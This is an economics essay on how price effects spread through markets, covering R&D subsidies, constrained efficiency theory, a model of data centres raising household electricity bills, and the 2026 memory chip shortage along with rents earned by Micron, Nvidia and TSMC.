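Imports explain much of that gap between purchases and production. They grew from less than 5 percent of US equipment investment in 1967 to more than half in 2015. The supply of ordinary equipment to American buyers therefore seems to have been more elastic than Goolsbee first estimated. But a US tax credit raises demand in one country, whose buyers can turn to factories elsewhere. Imports can add much less supply when demand for the same equipment rises worldwide.

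Goolsbee's other study concerned people, who take longer to train than most machines take to build. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer 2001) explains the problem by noting that spending on researchers equals their number times their average wage. If the number cannot change, a subsidy only raises the wage. A firm can then hire more scientists only by taking them from another firm.

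*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998) compared federal research spending with scientists' pay in a national household survey. During the defence build-up from 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 percent relative to GDP. Romer reports estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation, although Romer calls the data "crude".

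Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government R&D policies produce may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they count pay rises as research. Companies without federal money also had to pay researchers more. A computer maker competing for electrical engineers could therefore afford less research, which is a pecuniary externality of the defence programme.

Dutch evidence also shows that subsidies raise researchers' pay. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, used firm-level data from 1997 to 2004 to study a tax scheme that covered part of research wages. When the share of pay it covered rose by 10 percent, wages rose by about 2 percent at first and 2.4 percent in the long run. Scarcity may not be the only reason, because employees might bargain for part of their employer's subsidy even if scientists were plentiful.

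How long scientists keep such gains depends on how quickly others can enter their field. Romer found that American undergraduates responded little, with US universities awarding no more bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1995 than in 1981. More of the response came from abroad. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens receiving doctorates in science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of foreign recipients doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

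## When harm through prices makes an economy less efficient

The argument for leaving price effects alone assumes that a price change does not worsen a failure in another market. In the 1980s economists showed that this assumption fails in almost any economy where buyers lack information or people cannot insure against every risk. A rise in the price of memory or electricity can then make the economy less efficient, as well as moving money from buyers to sellers.

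Every real economy falls short of an ideal one, so comparing the two is not very informative. Economists instead ask whether an economy is constrained efficient, meaning that a planner facing the same market limits as everyone else could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If nobody sells insurance against a memory shortage, for example, the planner cannot offer it either. Geanakoplos, Magill and colleagues (1990), in *Generic Inefficiency of Stock Market Equilibrium When Markets Are Incomplete*, trace the idea to a 1967 article by Peter Diamond.

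### Gains and losses that no longer cancel

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, start from the standard case, in which a price rise gives sellers what buyers lose on the units still sold. A buyer who gives up a memory module because its price rises by $1 loses very little, since they were almost indifferent to buying it.

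Such changes of plan are harmless only if prices reflect what things are worth. Suppose buyers value a good used laptop at $400 and a bad one at $200 but cannot tell them apart. If half of those on sale are good, buyers pay $300. An owner who wants at least $320 for a good laptop won't sell, although a buyer would value it at $400. Then a memory shortage makes new laptops more expensive, and buyers will pay $40 more for any used one. At $340 the owner sells. The buyer gets a laptop worth $440 that the owner would have given up for $320, so the price rise makes possible a sale that creates $120 of value.

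Greenwald and Stiglitz treat average quality as one of the unpriced influences that economists write after a semicolon, like z in F(m, n; z). Other examples are the time people spend in queues and the prices they will face in a future against which they have no insurance. For a small tax in an economy without other taxes, they derive a test:

net gain = change in firms' profits due to z − extra income households need to offset the change in z

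The gain is zero if the tax does not change z or if z does not affect anyone. Otherwise, some tax or subsidy can nearly always make everyone better off.

The effect does not shrink as the economy grows. In a market with a million buyers, one extra purchase may raise the price by only a millionth of a dollar, but a million people pay it, so the total is still $1. The sellers' gain offsets the buyers' loss in a market without distortions, but may offset only part of it when there are distortions.

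Showing that a helpful tax exists is much easier than finding it. Greenwald and Stiglitz concede that their simple policy rules disappear once an economy has several distortions at once, and they leave out the politics of setting taxes. They hope that one effect will sometimes dominate. For example, knowing how many accidents an alcohol tax prevents may be enough to judge it.

### Missing insurance

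Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations*, proved a general result about missing insurance. In their model, people trade a limited set of financial assets, learn what has happened (for instance, whether the harvest failed), and then trade goods. In almost every such economy, a planner could make everyone better off by slightly changing who holds the existing assets. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a tiny change in people's tastes or possessions would usually eliminate them.

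Unlike any single trader, the planner can change later prices by changing who holds the assets. The result therefore requires at least two goods, because with only one there is no relative price to change. Diamond had found that a stock market could allocate investment efficiently in that case.

*Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) gives a numerical example with two groups of producers and two goods, say wheat and olives. Next year is equally likely to be wet or dry. A wheat grower who prepares only for a wet year harvests 2 units if it is wet and nothing if it is dry. One who prepares only for a dry year harvests 1 unit if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. For olives, the yields are reversed. Growers can also split their effort between the two kinds of year. Nobody sells insurance.

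Growers acting individually put about 56 percent of their effort into preparing for the weather that suits their crop and the rest into protecting themselves against the other kind. If all of them raised that share to 60 percent, everyone's expected welfare would rise as much as it would from having about a quarter of one percent more of both goods. Wheat would be cheaper in wet years, when olive growers are poor, and more expensive in dry years, when they can afford it. Likewise, olives would be cheaper in dry years, when wheat growers are poor, and more expensive in wet years. These price changes would provide some of the missing insurance, but no single farmer grows enough to cause them.

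In this example people take too little risk. Lee and Zeckhauser find that with different yields everyone would gain from taking less risk, so we can't tell from the missing insurance alone whether people should take more risk or less.

Geanakoplos and colleagues extended the result to companies' investment decisions. They showed that even if everyone forecasts future prices correctly, a planner could nearly always make everyone better off by redirecting investment and making transfers between people beforehand. For instance, a memory maker deciding whether to build a factory counts the revenue it expects in a boom. It does not consider that the factory would lower memory prices, which would help laptop makers who could not insure against the boom and hurt rival memory makers.

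### Distributive and collateral externalities

In *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, Dávila and Korinek (2016) distinguish two ways price effects cause inefficiency. A distributive externality arises when a price change moves money between people who value it differently at different times or in different events. A collateral externality arises when a price change alters how much people can borrow, because lenders cap loans at a fraction of an asset's value.

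A memory boom could produce a distributive externality. Suppose the boom has a one in ten chance of happening. Laptop makers expect to be short of cash if it does, so they would pay 13 cents today for a promise of $1 in the boom. Memory makers expect to have plenty of cash and would sell that promise for 9 cents, but no market for it exists. If all the laptop makers held slightly larger stocks of memory, the price in the boom might be $1 lower per module. On the 50 modules they still needed to buy, they would save $50, which is worth $6.50 to them today. Memory makers would lose the same $50, which is worth $4.50 to them today. If laptop makers paid memory makers $5.50 today in return, both sides would be $1 better off.

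The total gain of $2 is the product of three numbers: the 4-cent difference in how the two sides value a dollar in the boom, the 50 modules they trade, and the $1 change in price. If any of them is zero, there is no distributive externality. This argument compares a firm's own dollars in different situations, so unlike the earlier argument about poor buyers, it does not depend on who deserves the money more. The sign can also change, because a company such as Dell, which also sells AI servers, might be richer in a boom and value an extra dollar less.

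For the collateral kind, suppose many small firms each own a machine and have borrowed as much as they can against it, which is half its market price. When every firm has $1 less to spend, the price of a machine falls by 80 cents. Each firm can then borrow 40 cents less, so it cuts its spending again and the price falls further. In total, each firm's spending falls by 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about $1.67. A firm deciding whether to borrow another dollar counts only the dollar it must repay, because its own debt barely affects the price of machines.

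This effect also depends on three things, namely how much firms would gain from a looser borrowing limit, how far the limit depends on the asset's price, and how far that price depends on the firms' cash. Dávila and Korinek show that it generally leads to too much borrowing. Investment may be too high or too low, because some assets need expensive repairs in a crisis, when borrowers are at their limits, while others reliably earn cash. They write that "anything goes" with distributive externalities, which can make borrowing and investment either too high or too low.

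They also warn against treating a crash as proof of inefficiency. In one of their examples, firms short of cash sell machines at very low prices to less productive owners. The outcome is still constrained efficient, because the firms could buy full insurance beforehand and their borrowing limit does not depend on market prices. Economies can also be inefficient without any forced sales.

### A model of data centres and electricity bills

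*Data Centers and Electricity Bills* (Lee and Schmalz, 2026) applies the collateral argument to households near data centres. Its model has three periods and a fixed supply of electricity. In the first period, households borrow without knowing how strong electricity demand will be. In the second, they learn the strength of demand, θ, repay the first loan, pay for electricity and take out a new loan. A high θ represents the arrival of a data centre. In the third, they repay the second loan and receive all the money that the utility collected.

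Two relations drive what happens in the second period:

other spending = cash after repaying the first loan + new loan − electricity bill

new loan ≤ κ × price of the household's asset

The asset is a claim on income in the third period, and Lee and Schmalz compare it to a house. When households are short of money, they value immediate cash more and will pay less for an asset that pays later, so its price falls.

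Suppose a household wants to spend $100 on things other than electricity and has $70 in cash. Its asset is worth $100 in normal conditions and κ is 0.5, so it can borrow up to $50. If its electricity bill is $10, it borrows $40. If the bill is $20, it borrows the full $50. In both cases it spends $100 on other things and uses the returned utility revenue to help repay the loan. The higher bill changes only the timing of payments, so nothing is lost.

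The borrowing cap starts to bind at a demand of

θ* = (cash + κ × normal asset price − desired spending) ÷ (electricity bill per unit of θ)

The top of the fraction is the largest bill the household can pay without cutting other spending, here 70 + 50 − 100 = $20. Households that borrowed more in the first period have less cash left and reach the limit sooner.

Now suppose demand is strong enough to make the bill $30. The household can borrow only $50, so its other spending falls to $90. Assume also that preferences take the common logarithmic form, so the prices of the asset and of electricity both move in proportion to other spending. The asset's price then falls to $90, which lowers the borrowing limit to $45. The bill falls to $27, because poorer households will not pay as much for electricity. Together these changes reduce other spending to $88. The process continues in ever smaller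 steps until other spending reaches $87.50.

| Bill at normal spending | Actual bill | New loan | Other spending | Asset price | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10.00 | $40.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | 0 |
| $20 | $20.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | 0 |
| $30 | $26.25 | $43.75 | $87.50 | $87.50 | $0.85 |
| $40 | $31.11 | $38.89 | $77.78 | $77.78 | $2.91 |

The efficiency loss is much smaller than the fall in spending because the household gets the money later. In the third row, it spends $12.50 less in the second period and $12.50 more in the third period. The 85-cent loss measures how much the household would have preferred to spend that money earlier.

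### The cost of moving away

Lee and Schmalz next consider a household whose own need for electricity has not grown. It cannot use less than it already does, so it pays the higher price along with its neighbours. Another city has no data centre, and the bill there is $10. Moving costs money in the second period, but the household gets it back in the third. (Lee and Schmalz have in mind expenses such as fitting out a new home, which bring benefits later.)

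With the same numbers, a household facing the $30 level of demand moves if moving costs less than $10, and it can still spend $100 on other things. If moving costs between $10 and $22.50, it moves but has to cut its spending. Above $22.50, it is better off staying, with $87.50 to spend. If households in the other city are also at their borrowing limits, even a fairly small moving cost can keep the household where it is.

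Moving costs do damage in this example only because they fall due when the household cannot borrow. Without the borrowing cap, it could pay the higher bill and spend $100 in either city.

### Early rebates and a tax on borrowing

Since the trouble is one of timing, Lee and Schmalz suggest giving households some of the utility's revenue back earlier. The share needed to lift them off the borrowing limit is

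1 − (largest affordable bill ÷ actual bill)

With a $30 bill, the required rebate is 1 − 20 ÷ 30, or one third of the bill. A $10 rebate in the second period restores spending to $100, and the asset's price stays at $100. A $40 bill would require a rebate of half. The rebate should not depend on how much electricity a household uses, because that would weaken the incentive to save power. Lee and Schmalz expect a similar benefit from companies' promises to pay higher electricity rates and hire local workers, which would leave households with more money while bills are high.

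The planner in the test of constrained efficiency is not allowed to give a rebate, because a rebate gives households cash that no lender would advance. In effect, the utility is lending to them. A rebate may still be good policy, but it works by getting around the credit limit, and the utility must have the money to spare.

Their other remedy, a tax on first-period borrowing, leaves the credit limit in place. A household that borrows $1 less has $1 more to spend in the second period. In the $30 case, that dollar is worth about $1.14 in third-period money. If every household borrows $1 less, the asset's price rises by $1.25 and each can borrow another 62.5 cents, but the electricity bill also rises by 37.5 cents. Each household then spends $1.25 more in the second period and has 25 cents less in the third, which is worth about $1.18 altogether. The tax should make households take account of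 the extra 3.6 cents.

Lee and Schmalz's formula for the tax includes the rise in the asset's price but omits the rise in the electricity bill, so it would give a difference of 8.9 cents. If households thought the surge had a one in ten chance of happening, the formula would give a tax of about 0.9 percent of the amount borrowed. Including both effects would lower the tax to about 0.35 percent. If the bill exceeded what households could borrow, the effect on the bill would be larger than the effect on the asset's price, and households would be borrowing too little.

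Ottonello, Perez and Varraso (2022), in *Are Collateral-Constraint Models Ready for Macroprudential Policy Design?*, find that this type of inefficiency arises when borrowing limits depend on an asset's current price, but not when they depend only on its future price. They consider both kinds of model about equally plausible. If lenders near a data centre based borrowing limits only on a house's future price, a temporary squeeze would not tighten those limits, and the asset-price argument for the tax would no longer hold.

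Economists also disagree about when to tax borrowing. In *Is Optimal Capital-Control Policy Countercyclical*, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe model countries that borrow abroad against collateral. The best policy in their model lowers taxes on borrowing in good times and raises them in bad times, whereas Lee and Schmalz would tax borrowing before trouble starts.

### How well the model fits real households

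Fixed supply is a reasonable assumption over a few months, but less so over several years. HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* describes a simulation in which wholesale electricity prices rise by 20 to 40 percent in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas if nobody builds new generating capacity. Texas gets less of the new demand than Virginia and the Carolinas but loses twice as much output, because spare capacity and the cost of the next power plant differ between regions.

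Lee and Schmalz's model has no separate data centre. It represents one by making households want more electricity, and the households still use the whole supply. This leaves out both the power that real households might give up and the value of the computing that a data centre would do with it. Electricity in the model also gets cheaper as households run short of money, but a data centre's demand would not fall just because its neighbours were poorer. The model may understate the harm in this respect. If the bill in the example stayed at $30, other spending would fall to $80 and the loss would be $2.31 instead of 85 cents.

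The model also understates what households lose, because it returns all the utility's revenue to them. A real utility pays fuel suppliers, builders and shareholders, many of whom live elsewhere. If none of a $30 bill were returned, the household would be $30 poorer even with unlimited credit. Much of that loss could be a transfer to other people rather than an efficiency loss. But the part spent on fuel and new power lines uses up real resources, and an early rebate could return that money only if someone else covered the cost.

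The falling asset price is the least certain link. *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI*, a study of US counties from 1995 to 2020, finds that data centres raised house prices and incomes as well as electricity prices, so homeowners there could probably borrow more. However, the data end before the current buildout, and county averages can obscure neighbourhoods where electricity bills rose without any growth in jobs.

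The spiral also has to converge. With the logarithmic preferences used above, Lee and Schmalz's conditions require that the most households can borrow against their assets is less than one period's normal spending. Mortgages are often several times a family's yearly spending, so a period would have to last many years, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that supply is fixed.

The households in the model are identical, so they all reach their borrowing limits together. Lee and Zeckhauser found that distributive externalities disappear when people are "all in the same boat", so Lee and Schmalz rely on collateral externalities. In a real town, some people have savings. If enough of them would still buy the asset at $100, its price would not fall and no spiral would start. A household at its limit with a $30 bill would then spend $90 on other things and lose about 54 cents, less than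 a quarter of the $2.31. The loss is therefore large only if so many households are constrained that the others cannot keep the asset's price up.

Lee and Schmalz estimate none of these quantities and leave the size of the effect to future research. A rough calculation can start from the increases they mention of $16 to $18 in monthly bills in parts of Maryland and Ohio, or about $200 a year. If the money returns a year later, and a household at its borrowing limit would give up $1.20 then to have $1 now, that household loses at most $40 a year. If 30 percent of households are in that position, the average loss is $12 per household, or 6 percent of the increase in bills. The average loss would reach 10 percent if half of all households were at their limits, or a quarter if a spiral doubled the effect.

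Those shares are more plausible in a poor neighbourhood than across a state. But many poor households rent, so they have no house to borrow against. They may still be unable to borrow enough to cover a higher bill, so an early rebate would help them even if house prices don't affect how much they can borrow.

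## Memory chips and AI processors

Memory chips are a clearer test of these ideas than household electricity, because their price rose almost fourfold in a year while supply grew slowly. Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of them.

### Why supply grows slowly

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell on a silicon chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips wired together vertically and placed beside an AI processor, which can then read data much faster. The head of a start-up working on rival memory designs estimates in *AI's memory chip shortage is quietly taxing the entire economy* (Rabii, 2026) that a wafer yields three times as much ordinary DRAM as HBM. At that ratio, if a factory that makes only ordinary DRAM moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 10 percent and its total memory output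 by almost 7 percent.

AI companies now want ordinary DRAM too. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, do much of their work on general-purpose processors, which use the same DDR5 memory as new PCs. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) reports, citing the market-research firm Counterpoint, that AI data centres now have two AI processors for each general-purpose one, down from four, and that Nvidia's newest racks attach 1.5 terabytes of DRAM to each general-purpose processor. That is as much memory as in more than 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

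HBM may even earn less per wafer than other DRAM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* quotes a Counterpoint analyst who sees the newest HBM heading towards $4 a gigabit, while DRAM as a whole averages $1.90. The silicon needed for one gigabit of HBM could instead make three gigabits of DRAM, worth $5.70 at the average price. Makers still produce HBM partly because they agree its price well in advance. Micron has already contracted most of its 2027 supply, at much higher prices.

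Making more wafers requires more factory space. The brokerage Moomoo's summary of Micron's June 2026 investor call lists construction times, permits and a shortage of skilled workers among the obstacles. According to Dolphin Research's notes on Micron's plans, a new factory in Idaho is due to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and a second one in late 2028. Micron also expects to ship in volume from a site in Taiwan by mid-2027, but it started with an existing building there. Memory makers used to get much of their growth in output by shrinking the cells so that each wafer held more bits. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis finds that this shrinking has slowed considerably, which makes supply more dependent on new factories.

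### Prices in 2026

Counterpoint puts DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, 369 percent more than a year earlier. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar.

Shipments, measured in bits, grew by about 4 percent over the previous quarter, according to *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. News reports often print that number next to the 369 percent annual rise in revenue as if both covered a year. The matching quarterly rise in revenue was 24.5 percent, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which cites another research firm, TrendForce. Together, the two quarterly figures imply that the average price per bit rose by about 20 percent in three months.

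In January Counterpoint Research (2026) forecast that DRAM production would grow 24 percent in 2026, and Micron gave investors a similar figure in June. Revenue was 4.69 times its level a year earlier, so with 24 percent more output the price per bit was about 3.8 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.24). For changes this large, the supply elasticity is the log change in quantity divided by the log change in price, ln 1.24 ÷ ln 3.8, or about 0.16.

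The same calculation needs fewer assumptions for flash memory, which keeps files when the power is off. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports yearly growth of around 400 percent in revenue and 14 percent in bits.

| Third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier | DRAM | Flash memory |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 times | 5 times |
| Bits | 1.24 times | 1.14 times |
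| Price per bit | 3.8 times | 4.4 times |
| Implied supply elasticity | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Share of extra revenue that is higher price | 86% | 92% |

These elasticities are rough. Makers usually get more bits from each wafer every year whatever the price, so some of the growth was not a response to the boom. If DRAM output would have grown 15 percent anyway, the elasticity falls to about 0.06. Two other omissions push the estimates down. Counting bits understates the growth in capacity when wafers move to HBM, and the average price rises when makers shift sales toward expensive products, even if no single price changes. The DRAM column also compares a forecast for the whole year with revenue for one quarter.

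박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, reports that Micron's revenue for June to August 2026 was $54.2 billion, up from $11.3 billion a year earlier, and its operating profit was $43.8 billion, up from $3.7 billion. About 93 percent of the extra revenue therefore became profit. This is reasonably close to the 86 percent calculated for DRAM, given that production costs per bit have also been falling.

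Memory prices are still rising, though more slowly. Counterpoint found increases of 80 to 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter. It attributes the slowdown partly to price ceilings in long-term contracts and partly to PC and phone makers, who can hardly absorb further increases.

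### Who was priced out

TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments have fallen by about 20 percent. In June, IDC had forecast a drop of only 11.3 percent for PCs. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight 16-gigabit chips, which together cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026, an increase that many buyers of cheap laptops could not afford.

Some customers still buy a device but get less for their money. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) describes PC brands fitting smaller drives in mainstream models, and phone makers using up their stocks of storage chips while ordering just enough to stay on good terms with suppliers. Shipment figures don't measure this loss of quality. PC makers are also buying DRAM aggressively because they fear that 2027 will be worse, and this buying worsens the current shortage.

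Carmakers can afford higher memory prices much more easily than laptop makers can. Micron's management says a highly automated car needs more than 200 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as today's partly automated models. The roughly 20 gigabytes in a current model take ten chips, which at the DDR5 price rose from $87 to $480 per car. That is about 1 percent of the price of a $40,000 car. A carmaker's greater risk is being unable to get the right chips at any price, because it cannot sell an unfinished car.

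Samsung had 38 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter and made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, or roughly $80 billion, but its mobile and network division made a loss. If Samsung supplied that division with memory at cost, the division's accounts would look better, but the group would be no richer, because each chip in a Samsung phone is one that it could have sold to a cloud company at the market price.

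AI companies also pay for the shortage they have helped to cause. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 50 percent. If so, for every $100 they spend in 2026, their spending on everything except memory would fall from $53 that year to $48 in 2027. They would then buy fewer processors and buildings, unless those became cheaper. The 2027 forecast is hard to believe, because Alphabet spends only about 65 percent of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, so a 68 percent share for memory would leave nothing for processors. But even if memory's share were much lower, growth in capital spending would greatly overstate growth in computing capacity.

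Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers, though he later complained that people had taken the remark out of context. The argument behind it is reasonable, since a cloud company can keep a server's memory busy around the clock, while a laptop's is idle most of the day. This is one reason AI companies are willing to pay more for memory, and in the standard analysis their higher bids already reflect this fuller use.

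### Scarcity, quasi-rent or market power

The memory makers' extra profit is a rent, because they would have kept running their existing factories for far less. How long the rent lasts, and whether it involves any waste, depends on why memory prices are so high.

Scarcity explains the rise in DRAM prices better than market power does. In the third quarter of 2025, the three big companies had 92 percent of DRAM revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year later their share had fallen to 88 percent, yet the price had almost quadrupled. CXMT, a Chinese maker, increased its share from 5 to 9 percent over the same period. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that CXMT's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 89.5 percent, slightly above Micron's 87 percent. In Ricardo's terms, the price has risen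 so high that even the least productive supplier earns a large rent.

High profits at a smaller rival do not rule out collusion, because a cartel that restricts output also raises the price that firms outside it receive. Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, have colluded before, pleading guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices with rivals between 1999 and 2002.

Evidence that manufacturers are holding back supply is weaker for the present boom. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (October 2026) reports that manufacturers "continue to restrict shipments" and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if makers are cutting deliveries to smaller customers and sending more to data centres. PC Gamer's *Samsung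 and other memory manufacturers reportedly leave DDR5 buyers hanging* describes Samsung delaying its contract prices by a few weeks in late 2025, but any seller who expects prices to rise has a reason to wait, with or without market power. If makers were hoarding finished chips, their stocks should have grown, but stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

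Restraint is more plausible in decisions about new factories, and it would not require an agreement. When a company sells more memory, it lowers the price of everything it already sells. If its rivals do not react, the revenue it keeps from an extra dollar of sales is

1 − (its market share ÷ demand elasticity)

| | Market share | Kept if demand elasticity is 0.5 | Kept if demand elasticity is 1 |
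|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 38% | 24 cents | 62 cents |
| SK hynix | 29% | 42 cents | 71 cents |
| Micron | 21% | 58 cents | 79 cents |
| CXMT | 9% | 82 cents | 91 cents |

Micron's production costs are about 13 cents per dollar of sales. If Samsung's are similar, expansion is still profitable for it at today's prices, even with the lower elasticity. It would stop being profitable once the price had fallen by a little under half, because production would then cost more than 24 cents per dollar of sales. CXMT would gain from expanding until the price had fallen by more than 80 percent. With an elasticity of 1, which is more realistic over the years it takes to build a factory, Samsung would also gain from expanding until the price had fallen by almost 80 percent. Market power may therefore matter little now but much more later, when it could stop prices from falling all the way to cost.

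The makers are building more capacity. Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported in March that Micron would spend more than $25 billion in the financial year to August. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Micron now plans to spend about that much in the following six months alone, with most of the increase going on new factories. But Micron also had $33.2 billion left over after investment in a single quarter, and it intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. It may be holding back to protect its margins, but it may also be unable to build faster or afraid of having too much capacity when the boom ends.

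That fear has a basis in the industry's history. Fortune (2026) describes a recurring cycle in which high prices lead manufacturers to overinvest, supply floods the market and prices collapse. Because high prices eventually bring new supply, most of the present profit is best described as what Marshall called quasi-rent, and some of it makes up for past and future slumps.

TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (April 2026) projected DRAM operating income of $1.6 trillion on revenue of $2 trillion over 2026–2028, which implies costs of $0.4 trillion. At Micron's operating margin of 26 percent in its 2025 financial year, the same costs would bring a profit of only about $0.14 trillion. The difference, almost $1.5 trillion, would be rent, before any allowance for bad years.

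Most forecasts have the shortage lasting into 2028. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production before 2028. Micron's management expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and cannot say when it will catch up with demand, though Micron benefits if customers believe this and sign contracts early. The chairman of Transcend, which makes memory modules, thinks prices will soon level off.

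Some analysts doubt that profits will return to normal even then. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports growing expectations that long-run margins will settle above those of earlier cycles, as large buyers sign longer contracts. Longer contracts should make memory a safer business, and investors normally accept lower profits when risk is lower. If margins stay high for years after the new factories open, market power will be a more likely explanation than it is today.

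### Nvidia and TSMC

Nvidia designs most of the processors used for AI. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of profit per dollar of revenue. A year earlier it had earned $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion, also 56 cents per dollar. Over a similar period, Micron's net income rose from 28 to 70 cents per dollar of revenue.

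This difference suggests that the two companies earn different kinds of rent. When a shortage drives up the price of existing output, profit should grow faster than revenue, as it did at Micron. Nvidia's revenue doubled while its margin stayed the same, as one would expect if it sold more at a steady markup. The comparison isn't conclusive, because higher memory costs may have hidden a rise in Nvidia's markup, and Nvidia's net income includes gains on investments in other companies.

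Nvidia's markup comes mainly from better designs and from CUDA, the software that many AI programmers have used for years. Part of the markup is a return on research, including research on designs that failed. Another part is monopoly rent, to the extent that customers stay because rewriting their software would be expensive. Unlike land, AI processor designs are not in fixed supply. Google designs its own, and others can too if they spend enough. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a progress.org page on research by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, likewise places scarce computing power closer to quasi-rent than to land rent, because companies and governments are spending heavily to end the scarcity.

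TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's processors and also makes chips for Nvidia's competitors. TSMC's gross margin in the third quarter of 2025 was 59.5 percent, far below Micron's a year later. At the start of 2026, DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-price service, forecast revenue for the year of $218.7 billion for contract chipmakers worldwide and $551.6 billion for memory makers. DRAM makers alone then took in more than $440 billion in nine months.

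TSMC's profit resembles Ricardo's rent on better land, because its rivals struggle to match its most advanced processes. Suppose a wafer costs the same to process at TSMC and at a competitor, but TSMC gets 80 working chips from it and the competitor 60. A customer would pay TSMC a third more per wafer even in a perfectly competitive market. This advantage lasts only until the competitor catches up. TSMC may also earn a quasi-rent while its factories are full, and it has some monopoly power over customers who have no other supplier.

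If TSMC charges less than the full scarcity price, its customers keep the difference. Suppose TSMC can make only 100 processors, AI companies will pay $40,000 each for all 100, and Nvidia's other costs are $10,000 per processor. If TSMC charges $5,000 per processor, Nvidia earns $25,000 on each. If TSMC charges $15,000, Nvidia earns $15,000 on each, and AI companies still pay $40,000 because there are still only 100 processors. When TSMC charges less, it is like a landlord in Ricardo's theory who waives the rent. Some of Nvidia's profit may therefore be a scarcity rent on TSMC's factories.

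### Why a seller might charge less than the market would bear

A seller who expects to deal with the same customers for many years may not want to charge the highest price it can get today. Suppose a processor costs $15,000 to make and a company sells 100 a year at $40,000, earning $2.5 million a year. At $50,000 it would still sell 100 a year at first and earn $3.5 million. But after two years some customers would have designed their own processors, and the company would sell only 60 a year and earn $2.1 million. Total profit from the two prices would be equal after seven years, and the lower price would earn more from then on. A company that expected the boom to end in three years would charge $50,000.

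Nvidia has good reason to worry about this, since its largest customers can afford to design their own chips. It also benefits when many smaller companies use its processors, because their programmers learn its software and it depends less on a few large buyers. Very high prices could also attract the attention of competition authorities. TSMC's customers design products around its manufacturing processes years in advance, and they may hesitate to commit to a supplier that raises prices sharply in every shortage. If TSMC treats them well now, they are more likely to keep its factories busy in a slump.

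Memory makers gain less from such restraint. DDR5 chips from Samsung and Micron are close substitutes, so once the shortage ends, a PC maker can return to whichever is cheaper, even if the other supplier was more generous during the shortage. Even so, according to TrendForce, long-term contracts with price ceilings cover nearly half the DRAM that customers buy. The makers have accepted a limit on prices in exchange for more certain sales.

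A seller that charges less than the market price has to choose who gets the chips, and customers with a guaranteed allocation receive part of the rent. A small AI company with low priority gains nothing from Nvidia's lower list price if it has to lease the same processors from a cloud company at the market price.

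## Electricity

Electricity is harder to move than memory chips, which makers can ship to buyers anywhere in the world. Power plants have to generate electricity at almost the moment someone uses it, and the capacity of power lines limits how far it can travel. Electricity shortages are therefore regional, and the worst may last only a few hours.

In much of the United States, a grid operator runs a wholesale market in which power plants compete to supply each hour's electricity. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when it has enough. It pays every chosen plant the same price, set by the most expensive offer it accepted.

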